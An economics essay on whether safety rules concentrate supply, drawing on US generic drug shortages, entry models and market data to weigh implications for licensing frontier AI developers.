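# Do safety rules concentrate the supply of frontier AI? The evidence from drug shortages

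## The question and the two markets

Safety regulation sets conditions that a firm must meet before or while it sells a product. Part of the cost of meeting them is the same however much the firm sells. If that fixed cost is high, small sellers may leave the market or never enter it, and buyers come to depend on the few that remain.

Generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired, are the best-documented place to look for evidence that safety rules concentrate supply. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines, closely inspects their makers, and supply often fails. FDA's *Drug Shortages* (2019) uses the legal definition of a shortage, which is a period when demand or projected demand exceeds supply. The standards body USP found 75 drugs in shortage in 2025, according to CIDRAP's *US drug shortages have declined*, and 71% of them were sterile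 injectables, which enter the body by needle or drip and so must carry no microbes. Legislators are now writing safety rules for the most capable AI models, which raises the same question about AI.

BCG, a preparation of live bacteria that doctors put into the bladder to treat cancer, illustrates the worry, although it is a biological medicine rather than a generic. The French company Sanofi made one version in a Canadian factory, and the American company Merck made another. In 2012 Sanofi shut the factory after the FDA found 58 mould infractions and birds nesting in the air intake grills, the cancer magazine CURE reported. Merck, which had been supplying 30 to 40% of the US market, became the only supplier and doubled the amount it sent there. But world demand kept growing, and since 2019 Merck has rationed the drug among wholesalers according to their past purchases (Merck, 2024). Sanofi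 gave up returning to the US market in 2016 and wrote that no other company would take the product on, according to RAPS (2016), a publication for regulatory specialists. Merck announced a second plant in 2020 and expected building, inspection and approval to take five or six years. In a newer statement, Merck promises only an update on the opening date, due in early 2027, and says rationing will continue until then.

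It is tempting to read this as a story of regulation squeezing a market until it broke. But the inspectors had found birds in the air system, and a rule lax enough to keep that factory open would not obviously have served patients. The rationing also began seven years after the shutdown, and Merck attributes it to demand outrunning its capacity. At least three claims are tangled together here:

1. Safety rules reduce the number of suppliers.
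2. Having fewer suppliers makes supply fragile.
3. Both of these things hold for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because any one can be false while the others are true. A rule might remove only firms that were about to fail anyway. Two large suppliers with spare capacity might serve buyers more reliably than six small ones working at full capacity. And even if both effects are real in medicines, they might not carry over to AI developers, which have different costs and customers and face much lighter rules.

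### How a generic drug reaches the market and stays there

The inventor of a medicine has to run trials in animals and people to show that it is safe and that it works, but the maker of a copy generally does not. Under the Hatch-Waxman Amendments of 1984, the maker of a copy files an abbreviated new drug application, which mainly has to show bioequivalence. FDA's *Abbreviated New Drug Application (ANDA)* explains that the copy must deliver the same amount of active ingredient into the bloodstream in the same time as the original. One way to show this is to measure absorption in healthy volunteers.

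Skipping the trials makes it much cheaper to enter the market, and prices fall fast as makers enter. According to an FDA analysis cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Generic Drugs and GDUFA Reauthorization*, the first generic was priced only slightly below the brand. A second maker brought the average generic price down to nearly half the brand's, and many makers brought it to 20% of the brand's or lower. The price of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, fell from $2.62 a pill to three cents.

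The economists Wosińska and Frank (2023) point out in *Federal Policies to Address Persistent Generic Drug Shortages* that a company needs the FDA's permission to market a drug, and the factory needs the FDA's approval to make it. Moving a drug to another site can require new validation and studies comparing the drug made at the two sites. Manufacturers told Wosińska and Frank that moving a broad range of injectables takes a year or two. A rival with idle machines therefore cannot quickly start making a missing drug, which is a large part of why one factory closure can disrupt supply for so long.

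Once a drug is on the market, its maker has to follow good manufacturing practice, the quality rules for drug plants. These rules govern how the factory works because testing the finished product catches too little. A firm may test 100 tablets from a batch of two million. The rules cover raw materials, operating procedures, laboratories, staff training, and investigating problems. According to FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*, they are minimum requirements, and firms may choose how to meet them. But the rules require practice to be current, so equipment that was first-rate 10 or 20 years ago may fall short today. A firm can therefore face new compliance costs on a medicine that has not changed in decades and whose price has only fallen.

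FDA staff inspect plants in the United States and abroad. When they see what look like violations, they leave management a list of observations on Form 483. The list is not a final verdict. Draft guidance from FDA (2026) recommends a written reply within 15 business days. Replying is voluntary, but companies must correct violations. A good reply assesses the risk from drugs already in stock or on sale and reports an investigation into the root cause. It also sets out corrective and preventive actions, with target dates and a way to check whether they worked. The agency will not ordinarily delay a warning letter to read a late reply, and it can still act after a company promises repairs.

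The law treats any drug from a non-compliant plant as "adulterated", even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself. As a next step, the FDA can ask a judge to let officials seize the stock or to order the company to stop breaking the rules. The FDA notes that such cases often end in orders to repair buildings, test more and retrain staff. The company may well stop production before any court action, as Sanofi did. Clearing out mould or stray metal shavings can require halting a line or a whole site, and some owners decide that the repairs are not worth making.

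When one plant makes a large share of a necessary medicine, strict enforcement would cause a shortage, so the FDA often lets the manufacturer temporarily depart from the rules. Wosińska and Frank describe this as a too-important-to-fail problem. It complicates the first claim, because strict rules may reduce the number of suppliers, but having few suppliers also leads the FDA to relax the rules. Anyone who only compares strictness with the number of suppliers could mistake one effect for the other.

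### Why hospitals buy on price

Hospitals are the main buyers of sterile injectables, and the way insurers pay them rewards buying cheaper drugs. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, pays a hospital one sum for an inpatient stay, including most drugs, so the hospital keeps whatever it saves on them. Outpatient care works similarly when the day's drugs cost under $135. Above that amount, Medicare pays the average cost across manufacturers, so the hospital does best by buying a version that costs less than average.

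Nearly all hospitals bargain through group purchasing organisations, which negotiate prices for their members. Three of them, Vizient, Premier and HealthTrust, represent hospitals with 37%, 28% and 15% of US beds. Their contracts run for one to three years and generally do not guarantee any purchases. Many also contain a best-price clause, which lowers the contract price if the group finds a better offer elsewhere, so the contract price is in effect a ceiling (Wosińska, 2023, *Written Testimony Before the U.S. Senate Committee on Finance*). Members can still buy off contract, and pharmacists told Wosińska and Frank that they would make the necessary computer changes to save as little as $5,000.

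One reason hospitals don't pay a little more for a dependable maker is that they cannot easily tell which makers are dependable. The FDA blacks out product names in the inspection reports it releases, and a drug's label may list the firm it was made for but not the firm that made it. Hospitals also bear only a small part of the harm from shortages. An unpublished FDA analysis put the social cost of a single 2011 shortage, of the blood-pressure drug norepinephrine, at $13.7 billion, or more than $2 million per hospital. Wosińska and Frank estimate that the extra labour from all shortages in a year costs a hospital about $66,000. Adding the more expensive substitutes that hospitals have to buy brings this to roughly $100,000. The social cost estimate depends on the money value placed on deaths, so the exact ratio means little, but only a very odd valuation would close the gap.

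All this supports a serious alternative to the first claim. A factory owner under constant price pressure may put off maintenance, fail an inspection and leave the market. The inspection comes last, but a buyer who pays only three cents a pill also contributes to the owner's exit.

### What a frontier developer sells, and which rules it may meet

To make a frontier model, a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google processes huge amounts of text and other data on many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This training run sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The trained model is a very large file.

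Most developers keep a model's weights to themselves and sell access to the model. Individuals use an app, often by subscription. Businesses connect their own software through an interface (an API) and pay according to how much text goes in and out. Other developers release the weights for anyone to download and run, and these models are called open-weight. The difference matters a good deal for how fragile the supply is. When a factory closes, a hospital has at least a few days' stock on the shelf. The customer of a hosted model has no stock and loses the product as soon as the developer switches it off. Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the model indefinitely, provided they can find the computers to run it on.

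A developer may face three kinds of safety rule. The lightest requires it to publish a safety plan stating which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California enacted such a rule in 2025. A heavier kind requires testing or an audit, in which the developer or an outsider examines the model or checks whether the developer has followed its plan. The heaviest forbids anyone to release the model until a public authority approves it.

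Generic drugs need approval and their makers are inspected, so the drug record bears fairly directly on proposals to license AI models, but only loosely on a duty to publish a document. However, a generic maker needs approval only once for a drug it may sell for decades, whereas frontier developers replace their models every few months and, under licensing, would have to seek approval each time.

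### Fixed cost, marginal cost and concentration

A fixed cost does not depend on how much a supplier sells, while a marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. A drug maker's plant is a fixed cost, and a new one for the final sterile stage of production can cost more than $500 million. The ingredients and glass for one more vial are marginal costs. For an AI developer, the training run is a fixed cost, and the computing needed to answer one more request is a marginal cost.

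The annual fee that generic makers pay the FDA for each plant shows why the distinction matters. In fiscal 2017 it was $258,646 for a domestic factory making finished drugs. That is about 26 cents a vial for a plant making a million vials a year, which is a lot in a market where buyers switch over pennies, but only about a quarter of a cent for a plant making a hundred million. Fixed costs also discourage new firms from entering during a shortage. AcademyHealth argues that a firm that must first build a sterile plant needs prices to rise a lot and stay high until it has earned back the investment, which is rare.

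Some compliance costs grow with output, though. A drug maker that tests every batch pays more as it makes more batches, and an AI developer that screens users' requests for dangerous content pays more as requests increase. Rules like these raise costs for every firm without favoring large ones. So it helps to ask how a safety rule's cost grows with sales before asking how much the rule costs.

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all suppliers. Suppose two firms make a drug, one with 60% of sales and the other with 40%. The HHI is 60² + 40² = 5,200. An even split would give 5,000 and a 90–10 split 8,200, so the HHI reflects how unequal the shares are, which a count of suppliers does not. If the smaller firm shuts its plant for good and the larger one takes over its customers, the HHI rises to 10,000,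 the value for a monopoly.

The HHI measures only sales. Two firms with equal shares score 5,000 even if both buy their active ingredient from the same factory. That factory is a single point of failure, meaning a plant, firm or input whose loss cuts off supply that nobody else can quickly replace. The HHI also doesn't measure whether the surviving firm has room to expand, which is what mattered for BCG patients.

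### What the evidence can show

Economic theory can show when a fixed cost reduces the number of suppliers and when having fewer suppliers makes a market less reliable, but not how large these effects are. Market records show whether the number of suppliers and the number of shortages move together, but a small market tends to have few makers and low profits whatever the rules are. To separate the effect of a rule from the effect of market size, economists look for a natural experiment, a change that affects some firms or drugs more than others. They use the less affected ones to estimate what would have happened without the change.

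Plant shutdowns are evidence about the second claim because they show how quickly rivals fill a gap. Their only evidence about the first is what companies say about why they closed, and a company closing a dirty factory has good reason to blame the regulator. Trials of remedies also help. If easier entry brings in new suppliers but shortages persist, the number of suppliers was not the main problem.

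The evidence on AI is much newer. It consists of estimates of compliance costs, figures on market shares and prices, and a few episodes such as the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. An episode like this can show how customers coped once, but not how often such episodes will happen or whether customers would have coped better with more developers in the market.

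## Theory: fixed costs, supplier numbers and reliability

A fixed cost limits how many firms a market can support, because each extra firm must cover the full cost from a smaller share of sales and at a lower price. Economists usually model this in two stages. Firms first decide whether to pay the fixed cost and enter, and those that enter then compete. Polo (2019), in *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, reviews many versions of the competition stage and finds that, under very general conditions, each firm earns less as more firms enter.

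### How many firms fit in a market

The simplest version of the theory is competition in quantities, which the French mathematician Augustin Cournot described in 1838. Suppose buyers will pay a price of a − bQ per unit when suppliers sell a total quantity Q. Each additional unit costs a firm c to make, and each of n identical firms chooses its output taking the others' output as given.

A firm that sells one more unit gains the margin on it, a − bQ − c. But the extra unit also lowers the price by b on the q units the firm was already selling. The firm stops expanding when the two effects balance, so a − bQ − c = bq. Because the firms are identical, Q = nq, and solving for q gives (a − c)/(b(n + 1)). The margin is bq, or (a − c)/(n + 1). Multiplying the margin by the quantity gives each firm's earnings before its fixed cost:

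S/(n + 1)², where S = (a − c)²/b.

S measures the size of the market. It grows if there are more buyers, if they value the product more, or if the product gets cheaper to make. A monopolist earns S/4.

A firm enters only if it expects to earn at least its fixed cost, F, so the number of firms, n, is the largest whole number for which S/(n + 1)² is at least F. *Static Models of Oligopoly*, a set of lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, drops the whole-number requirement and gives n = √(S/F) − 1. Because of the square root, a market four times as large supports only about twice as many firms.

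The table shows what each firm would earn before fixed costs in two invented markets, in millions of dollars a year.

| Number of firms | Small drug market (S = 10) | AI market (S = 90,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 22,500 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 5,625 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 3,600 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 2,500 |

If the fixed cost of making the drug is 0.6, three firms enter, since a fourth would cut each firm's earnings to 0.4. If stricter quality rules double the fixed cost to 1.2, only one firm remains, because two would earn only 1.11 each. The gap between price and marginal cost then doubles, and patients get a third less of the drug. S is not the same as sales, but small markets are common. Berndt, Conti and Murphy (2017), in *The Landscape of US Generic Prescription Drug Markets, 2004-2016*, put median annual sales for a generic below $10 million.

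Suppose the fixed cost in the AI market is 3,000, most of it for training. Four developers enter, and each makes a profit of 600. A compliance cost of 50 reduces that profit to 550 and changes nothing else. A compliance cost above 600 would push out one developer, and one above 2,625 would push out two. The AI rule costs over 80 times as much as the drug rule, but no developer leaves because the market is so much larger.

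The result for AI depends partly on the starting fixed cost, though. If that had been 3,580, an extra 50 would have pushed one developer out. Corchón and Fradera, in *Comparative statics in Cournot free entry equilibrium*, prove for a much broader class of markets that a higher fixed cost never increases the number of firms, but may leave it unchanged. If the number of developers didn't have to be whole, the extra 50 would lower it from 4.48 to 4.43 in the AI market. So across many markets of roughly this kind, about one in twenty would lose a developer.

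Losing a firm does not always make society worse off, even before counting any safety benefit. A new firm takes some of its business from rivals, so society pays another fixed cost for output it would mostly have had anyway. In the drug market with a fixed cost of 0.6, the total benefit to buyers and makers, after all fixed costs, is highest with two firms, but three enter. This calculation assumes that production never breaks down, so it leaves out the value of having a second source.

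### What the model leaves out

Price competition can be much tougher than this. Wholesalers can switch generic suppliers with a few phone calls, and *Drug Shortages, Pricing, and Regulatory Activity* (Stomberg 2018) describes the result as close to an auction. In a pure price war, two identical makers undercut each other until the price equals marginal cost, and neither can cover any fixed cost. Such a market holds only one firm, however light the rules are. So if three makers sell a drug and only one remains after a new rule, the rule may have triggered exits from a market that price competition had already made fragile.

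Generic makers also sell hundreds of products, and one plant may make dozens of them. The cost of a cleaner plant is spread over everything it makes, so a maker with a broad range can stay in a market that would be too small to cover that cost alone. This makes supply look more robust than the drug example suggests, but if the plant closes, production of all its drugs stops at once.

The effect of a fixed cost also depends on when firms pay it. Owners can't recover money already spent on a plant by leaving the market, so a rule that makes new plants more expensive keeps entrants out but doesn't drive existing makers away. A yearly fee or a required upgrade can do both. *The Nature of Costs and the Number of Firms at Cournot Equilibrium* (Vickers, 1989) shows that when firms can still avoid the fixed cost after entering, the same market can settle at quite different numbers of firms. The formula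 is therefore only a rough guide for such markets.

Rules whose cost grows with output can also reduce the number of suppliers, because they raise the marginal cost c, which lowers S. If testing each batch raises c by a tenth of the gap between a and c, S falls from 10 to 8.1 and the third drug maker has to leave. A rule could also enlarge the market if buyers wanted more of a product they trusted.

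The assumption that the fixed cost is given fits AI worst, because developers choose how much to spend on training. A bigger market may lead them to spend more instead of making room for another firm. Polo treats such cases separately, as endogenous sunk costs, because concentration can persist however large the market becomes. If frontier AI works like this, the number of developers depends mostly on how much the leaders spend, and a compliance cost of 50 matters even less than in the example.

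### How the number of suppliers affects reliability

Suppose n suppliers share a market equally, none has spare capacity, and each fails independently with probability p in a given year. On average np suppliers fail and each failure removes 1/n of the supply, so the expected share lost is p, regardless of n. As n grows, the chance that all the suppliers fail in the same year, pⁿ, shrinks fast, while the chance that at least one fails rises.

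| Suppliers | Chance that each fails | Chance of some loss | Expected share lost | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 48.8% | 20% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 20% | 4% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 5% | 9.75% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A market with three unreliable suppliers has some kind of shortage nearly every other year, but it usually loses only a third of its supply, and doctors can often cope by reserving the drug for the patients who need it most. If a market's only supplier fails, there is no drug left to reserve. Counting shortages would therefore make the market with three suppliers look worse than a market with one equally unreliable supplier, although most patients would surely prefer three.

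The table also shows how a safety rule can remove a supplier and still make supply safer. If a rule cuts the number of suppliers from three to two and each one's chance of failure from 20% to 5%, the chance of losing everything falls from 0.8% to 0.25%. The rule would reduce that chance as long as it got each supplier's failure rate below about 9%.

Losing two of the three suppliers is much harder to make up for. A single supplier with a 5% failure rate loses less on average than three with 20% each, but is about six times as likely to leave patients with nothing. It would need a failure rate of 0.8% to make a total loss as unlikely as it is with three suppliers. So whether the rule in the drug example helped patients depends on how much worse a total loss is than a partial one, and the answer probably differs between a drug with good substitutes and one with none.

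Spare capacity has the largest effect on the expected loss. If each of the three unreliable suppliers can serve half the market, one failure causes no shortage, and the expected loss drops from 20% to 5.6%. Two suppliers with the same total capacity could each serve three quarters of the market, and the expected loss would be 12%. So more suppliers lower the expected loss only if the remaining ones can increase output when others fail.

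Competitive firms have little reason to pay for spare capacity. In *Medicare Reimbursements and Shortages of Sterile Injectable Pharmaceuticals*, Yurukoglu (2012) models manufacturers that choose their capacity before they know whose production will fail. If working capacity exceeds demand, the price drops to zero, and if it falls short, the price rises to the most that buyers will pay. Spare capacity therefore earns money only in a shortage. Competition also thins margins, which makes firms more willing to run out of stock. In this model, more competition can lead to more shortages than a planner would choose.

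Generic injectables seem to fit the assumption of no spare capacity fairly well. In a 2013 article quoted in Policy & Medicine's *FDA Drug Shortages*, Janet Woodcock, then head of the FDA's drug center, and Wosińska, then an economist there, reported that injectable production lines were generally full even before shortages surged. Only 11 of 900 applications for generic injectables between 2000 and 2011 (about 1%) named more than one factory for the finished drug, compared with almost 20% for brand-name injectables.

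Adding suppliers does less for reliability when they can all fail from the same cause. Suppose that, on top of each supplier's own risk, there is a 2% chance each year of something that stops every supplier at once, such as the loss of the one factory that makes the active ingredient. With three suppliers, each with a 20% failure rate, the chance of losing everything rises from 0.8% to 2.8%. Adding seven more suppliers only lowers it to 2%. A regulator can also create a shared cause by applying a new standard to every plant in the same year, which would make supply more fragile even if every maker stayed in business.

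One closure can also affect many products. Woodcock and Wosińska wrote that after a key plant for chemotherapy drugs shut in early 2010, the number of chemotherapy drugs in shortage rose from 4 to 24. Counting the suppliers of each drug separately would not show this risk.

### Quality that buyers cannot see

The arithmetic so far takes the failure rate as given, but a plant owner partly chooses it through spending on maintenance, staff and equipment. Woodcock and Wosińska argue that the market fails to reward that spending. Buyers cannot tell which factory is well run, so they regard approved copies of a drug as perfect substitutes. Testing can miss patchy contamination, and people rarely suspect the drug when a patient who is already very ill gets an infection. A maker that spends more on quality therefore cannot charge more, and rivals that spend less can undercut it. By their count, quality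 failures at the plants that finish the drugs directly caused 56% of the shortages of sterile injectables in 2011.

Stomberg adds the regulator to this argument. If buyers know only that a drug is on the market, its maker gains nothing by exceeding the standard required to keep it there, and will aim just to meet that standard. If inspections are infrequent, the maker may aim lower. He argues that maintenance is worth paying for only if it costs less than the profit the owner expects to lose in a shutdown.

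The drug market above shows how small that incentive can be. Suppose a failure costs a maker one year's earnings, and better maintenance would cut the yearly risk from 20% to 5%. If three makers each earn $625,000 a year, the maintenance is worth 15% of that to each of them, or about $94,000 a year. For a monopolist earning $2.5 million, it is worth $375,000. So fewer suppliers can mean better-kept plants. Adding competitors may not be enough to fix shortages, because it would shrink the earnings that make reliability worth paying for.

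The too-important-to-fail problem has the opposite effect. Woodcock and Wosińska argue that owners who expect leniency invest less in quality than they would if the agency enforced its rules regardless of shortages. A sole supplier has the most to lose from a shutdown, but it also has the least reason to expect one. Theory does not determine which effect is larger.

If the unseen-quality account is right, cutting compliance costs would do little for reliability, because an owner could keep the savings or pass them on in lower prices. Letting buyers see quality and pay for it would help more. In its 2019 report on shortages, the FDA accepted much of this and listed the market's failure to reward good quality systems as one of three root causes. According to Duke-Margolis (2023), there have been calls for a way to identify reliable makers since at least 2013.

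Drug Channels' *The FDA Updates Its View of Drug Shortages* (2013) called the FDA officials' claim that buyers ignore quality "powerful, but unsupported" and doubted that many buyers still thought supply was reliable after several years of shortages. It also noted that the FDA had an interest in blaming buyers, since a congressional committee had been blaming the FDA's inspections, and that the officials had left out the gray market, where resellers buy scarce drugs and mark them up. The makers never receive the higher price, so a shortage does not signal to other firms that they should enter.

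Woodcock and Wosińska limited their argument to generic sterile injectables, and GaBI Online's *Drug shortages linked to quality control costs* (2013) explains that makers of tablets and liquids can raise output more easily than makers of injectables. Yet Stomberg found that shortages of injectables and of other drugs rose almost together until 2013, with a correlation of 0.94. A cause specific to sterile production can't explain that, but thin margins and quality that buyers can't see could, since tablets have both.

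### Who gains from a costly rule

A rule that raises every firm's costs can still leave some firms better off. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued that a firm can gain from an industry-wide expense, even if its rivals stay in business, provided the market price rises by more than the firm's own average cost.

In the AI example, a rule that costs each developer 700 a year would make all four developers unprofitable, so one would leave. The remaining three would each earn 5,625, pay 3,700 and make a profit of 1,925, more than three times the 600 they made before. A developer confident of being among the three would have good reason to lobby for the rule. If the rule cost 50 instead, all four would stay and each would make 550.

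Smaller costs can matter in a growing market. If S rises to 110,000, a fifth developer can enter and just cover the fixed cost of 3,000, which cuts the profit of each of the other four from 1,400 to about 56. A compliance cost of 100 would keep the fifth developer out and leave the other four with a profit of 1,300 each. A rule can therefore make the market more concentrated without driving anyone out, by deterring a firm that would otherwise have entered.

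George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries seek regulation and largely shape it for their own benefit, which later economists have called regulatory capture. An industry that gains from limits on entry has a lot at stake and knows the subject well, while each customer loses too little to organise against those limits. Occupational licensing was one of his main examples.

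*Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent*, published by the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favors limited government, applies the argument to AI. Compliance costs of $2 million are 0.2% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in revenue but 20% for a startup with $10 million. OpenAI's leaders urged Congress in 2023 to license AI, and the article treats this as rational business strategy rather than conspiracy.

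The arithmetic is right, but it compares the wrong firms for the question of who can build a frontier model. A startup with $10 million in revenue could not pay for the training run with or without the rule. In the example above, $2 million is less than 0.1% of the fixed cost. The comparison better fits small companies that build products on other firms' models, if the rules cover them.

R Street's evidence from other industries is mixed. It reports that concentration among web technology vendors rose 17% within a week of the EU's data protection law taking effect in 2018, as websites dropped smaller vendors. Compliance costs could not have put vendors out of business that quickly. Websites seem instead to have chosen big vendors to be safe, which is another way a rule can concentrate a market. R Street also attributes a 30% fall in the number of US community banks between 2012 and 2019 to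 financial regulation, although American banks had been merging and closing for decades before that.

Capture is also hard to tell apart from sincerity, because a developer that thinks its product is dangerous may ask for the same licence as one that wants to shut out competitors. The details of their proposals are more informative. R Street prefers clear liability to required compliance systems, because a required system is a fixed cost. A developer that supports rules that exempt smaller rivals, or rules whose costs grow with sales, is at least not asking for the kind of rule that would protect it best.

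### Whether fewer developers would take fewer risks

So far, having fewer suppliers has mostly looked like a disadvantage, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason to think that fewer AI developers might be safer. It models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

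When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth e if the AI works, which happens with probability s, so the team gains se/μ per unit of safety cut. The cut also raises the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 75% with four teams, 67% with three and 50% with two.

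The result can reverse if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. With μ = 5, the same change lowers it from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more rivals. So fewer teams are safer when cutting corners matters a lot compared with skill, but may not be when skill matters more.

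These are strong assumptions for an industry that sells a product. The model has a single race with one winner, and only the winner's safety matters. Nobody enforces a minimum level of safety, which a safety rule would set, and a rule that raised s directly would lower the risk without removing any team. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) relaxes some of these assumptions. Its two developers compete over many rounds and share the market according to their speed, and the risk of disaster grows each time the eventual winner skips precautions. With only two developers, this model cannot show what happens when a third one leaves.

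People also take risks for reasons other than the number of rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the unsafe option, which was faster and paid more, even when the maximum risk to themselves was set at 90%. If falling behind makes developers reckless, a market with one leader and one struggling rival could be more dangerous than one with four closely matched developers.

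## Market records of supplier numbers and shortages

The entry model predicts that a small market will have only a few makers, and sales records can be used to count them. Berndt and colleagues used quarterly figures for late 2004 to late 2016 from QuintilesIMS, a company that tracks what American pharmacies and hospitals pay for prescription drugs.

Each molecule in each dosage form counts as a separate market. Atorvastatin tablets of every strength are one market, while famotidine tablets and famotidine injections are two. This suits the study of shortages because a hospital can't always give a tablet to a patient who needs an injection. However, the supplier counted is the firm that sells the drug, which may have hired another company to make it, so two suppliers can share one factory.

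### How many makers a generic drug has

From 2008 on, the median generic had two makers. About 40% of generics had only one, and a quarter had at least five or six. The median market was worth less than $10 million a year, and a typical maker sold about $400,000 of a given drug a year at the start of the period and about $800,000 at the end.

Whether markets became thinner over these 12 years depends on the measure.

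| Measure | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers of all prescription drugs | about 500 | about 650 |
| Prescription drugs on sale, by molecule and form | about 1,700 | about 2,250 |
| Median makers per generic | 2 to 3 | 2 |
| Mean makers per generic | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Generics with one maker | 39–40% | about 40% |
| Generics with two makers | 11% | 13% |

Berndt and colleagues conclude that the number of suppliers per market was falling. The median did fall, but the mean rose, and the HHI fell in most of the 15 drug classes they examined. It rose for hospital solutions, which are sterile fluids. The total number of manufacturers grew by about 30%, but so did the number of drugs, so the growth in firms did little to raise the number of suppliers in the typical market. On balance, I think the typical market had few suppliers throughout and perhaps slightly fewer at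 the end, while pills gained manufacturers on average. Most classes still had an HHI above 5,000, the score of a market with two equal firms.

The number of makers barely changed for injectables, the drugs most often in shortage. The median stayed at two makers per drug for all 12 years and the mean at about 2.7, compared with five to six for pills.

Drugs with fewer makers had higher prices. The estimates imply that a drug with two makers costs about a third more than one with three, although the gap is about half as large when Berndt and colleagues compare the same drug at different times. They were surprised that prices were not higher still, given how many generics had a single maker. They suggest that a few very large buyers may hold prices down by making suppliers compete, and that some firms stop selling a drug but keep their approval, so they could return if the price rose. A firm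 that stopped recently and kept its plant can resume with little delay, while one that gave up its approval has to apply again, at a direct cost of $1 million to $5 million. A count of current sellers leaves out dormant makers that kept their approval, and the FDA's published list did not separate them from the firms that had left for good.

### Entry and exit

Berndt and colleagues counted an entry when a firm sold a drug for at least two quarters after at least two quarters without sales, and an exit when a firm had no sales for at least two quarters after at least two quarters of sales. Entries into generic markets ran at about 150 a quarter in the early years, rose to just under 300 in early 2013, and fell to about 175 by 2016. Exits ran at about 100 a quarter until 2007 and reached about 210 in the second quarter of 2011 and again in 2014 and 2015.

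The 2011 peak came about a year and a half before the user fees on generic makers began, so the fees cannot explain it. Berndt and colleagues suggest that patent expirations contributed. Many best-selling drugs lost patent protection in 2011 and 2012, which gave makers a reason to move production from old generics to new, more profitable ones.

They also averaged entry and exit over four periods separated by changes in the law. The rates below are shares of all pairs of one firm and one generic drug in the market.

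| Period | Exits per quarter | Entries per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2004 to 2005 | 1.55% | 3.08% |
| 2006 to early 2010, after Medicare began covering more drugs | 1.89% | 2.83% |
| Late 2012 to 2016, after the fees began | 2.31% | 2.65% |

In the remaining period, between the Affordable Care Act of 2010 and the start of the fees, the exit rate was 2.37%. The rate was therefore slightly lower after makers had to pay the fees than just before. Accounting for the type of drug does not change this pattern.

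The fall in entry fits the fee explanation better, since a firm that expects to pay a yearly fee may decide not to enter the market. But entry had peaked as the wave of patent expiries passed, and it would probably have fallen anyway. Berndt and colleagues describe their results only as suggestive evidence that the fees and the Affordable Care Act may have unintentionally reduced competition.

Even in the last period, firms were joining generic markets slightly faster than they were leaving, with new pairs outnumbering lost ones by about 0.3% a quarter, down from 1.5% at the start. The data are also noisy, because about a tenth of the records show sales under $1,000 for a firm's drug in a quarter, and such small sales can look like entries or exits that never happened.

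### What it costs to enter an injectable market

In *An Examination of the Return on Investment of Generic Injectable Prescription Drugs*, a brief for the US health department, Holtkamp and Murphy (2024) estimated whether launching a generic injectable is profitable. They followed 447 of these drugs, launched between July 2018 and July 2021, for three years each. They had sales figures but no data on each firm's spending, so they used three estimates of the fixed cost of bringing one product to market.

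| Fixed cost per product | Products in profit after three years | Return for all products together |
|---|---|---|
| $5.9 million | 40% | 42% |
| $9.2 million | 30% | 17% |
| $12.2 million | 24% | 0% |

In the middle case, 70% of the products had not earned back their cost. The market as a whole still made money because a few products were very profitable, including six that each made more than $100 million. The average return is therefore a poor guide for a firm considering one more ordinary drug.

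Holtkamp and Murphy assume that ingredients and production take 42% of revenue, leaving 58% to cover the fixed cost. To recover a fixed cost of $9.2 million over three years, a product would need sales of nearly $16 million, or more than $5 million a year, before allowing for interest. In the 2016 sales records, three quarters of makers sold less than about $6 million a year of a given generic, and half sold less than $800,000. Those figures cover pills as well as injectables, but they suggest why a vacancy in a small market can stay open for years.

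Pills had a higher average return, 55% after three years. They were also less likely to run short and had nine makers per molecule in July 2024, against five for injectables. (Five is higher than the 2.7 above partly because this count combines products by molecule instead of separating dosage forms.) But only 41% of pills were in profit after three years, almost the same share as for injectables under the lowest cost assumption. How much worse injectables do financially depends heavily on the assumed cost.

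These estimates also do not separate the cost of safety rules from what any competent maker of a sterile drug would spend. Even without inspections, a firm would have to develop the product and learn to make it without contamination. Only part of the $9.2 million can be a compliance cost, and the study did not measure how large that part is.

### More makers and more shortages, 2006 to 2010

Generic sterile cancer injectables were at the centre of the shortage crisis around 2010. In *Economic Analysis of the Causes of Drug Shortages*, Haninger, Jessup and Koehler (2011), working for the health department, counted pairs of one manufacturer and one drug in this market. The number of pairs grew by 45% between 2006 and 2010, and new pairs outnumbered lost ones every year. Over the same years, the FDA's yearly count of shortages rose from 55 to 178, and its count for sterile injectables of all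 kinds rose from 25 to 132. If exits had caused the rise in shortages, the number of makers should have fallen as shortages rose.

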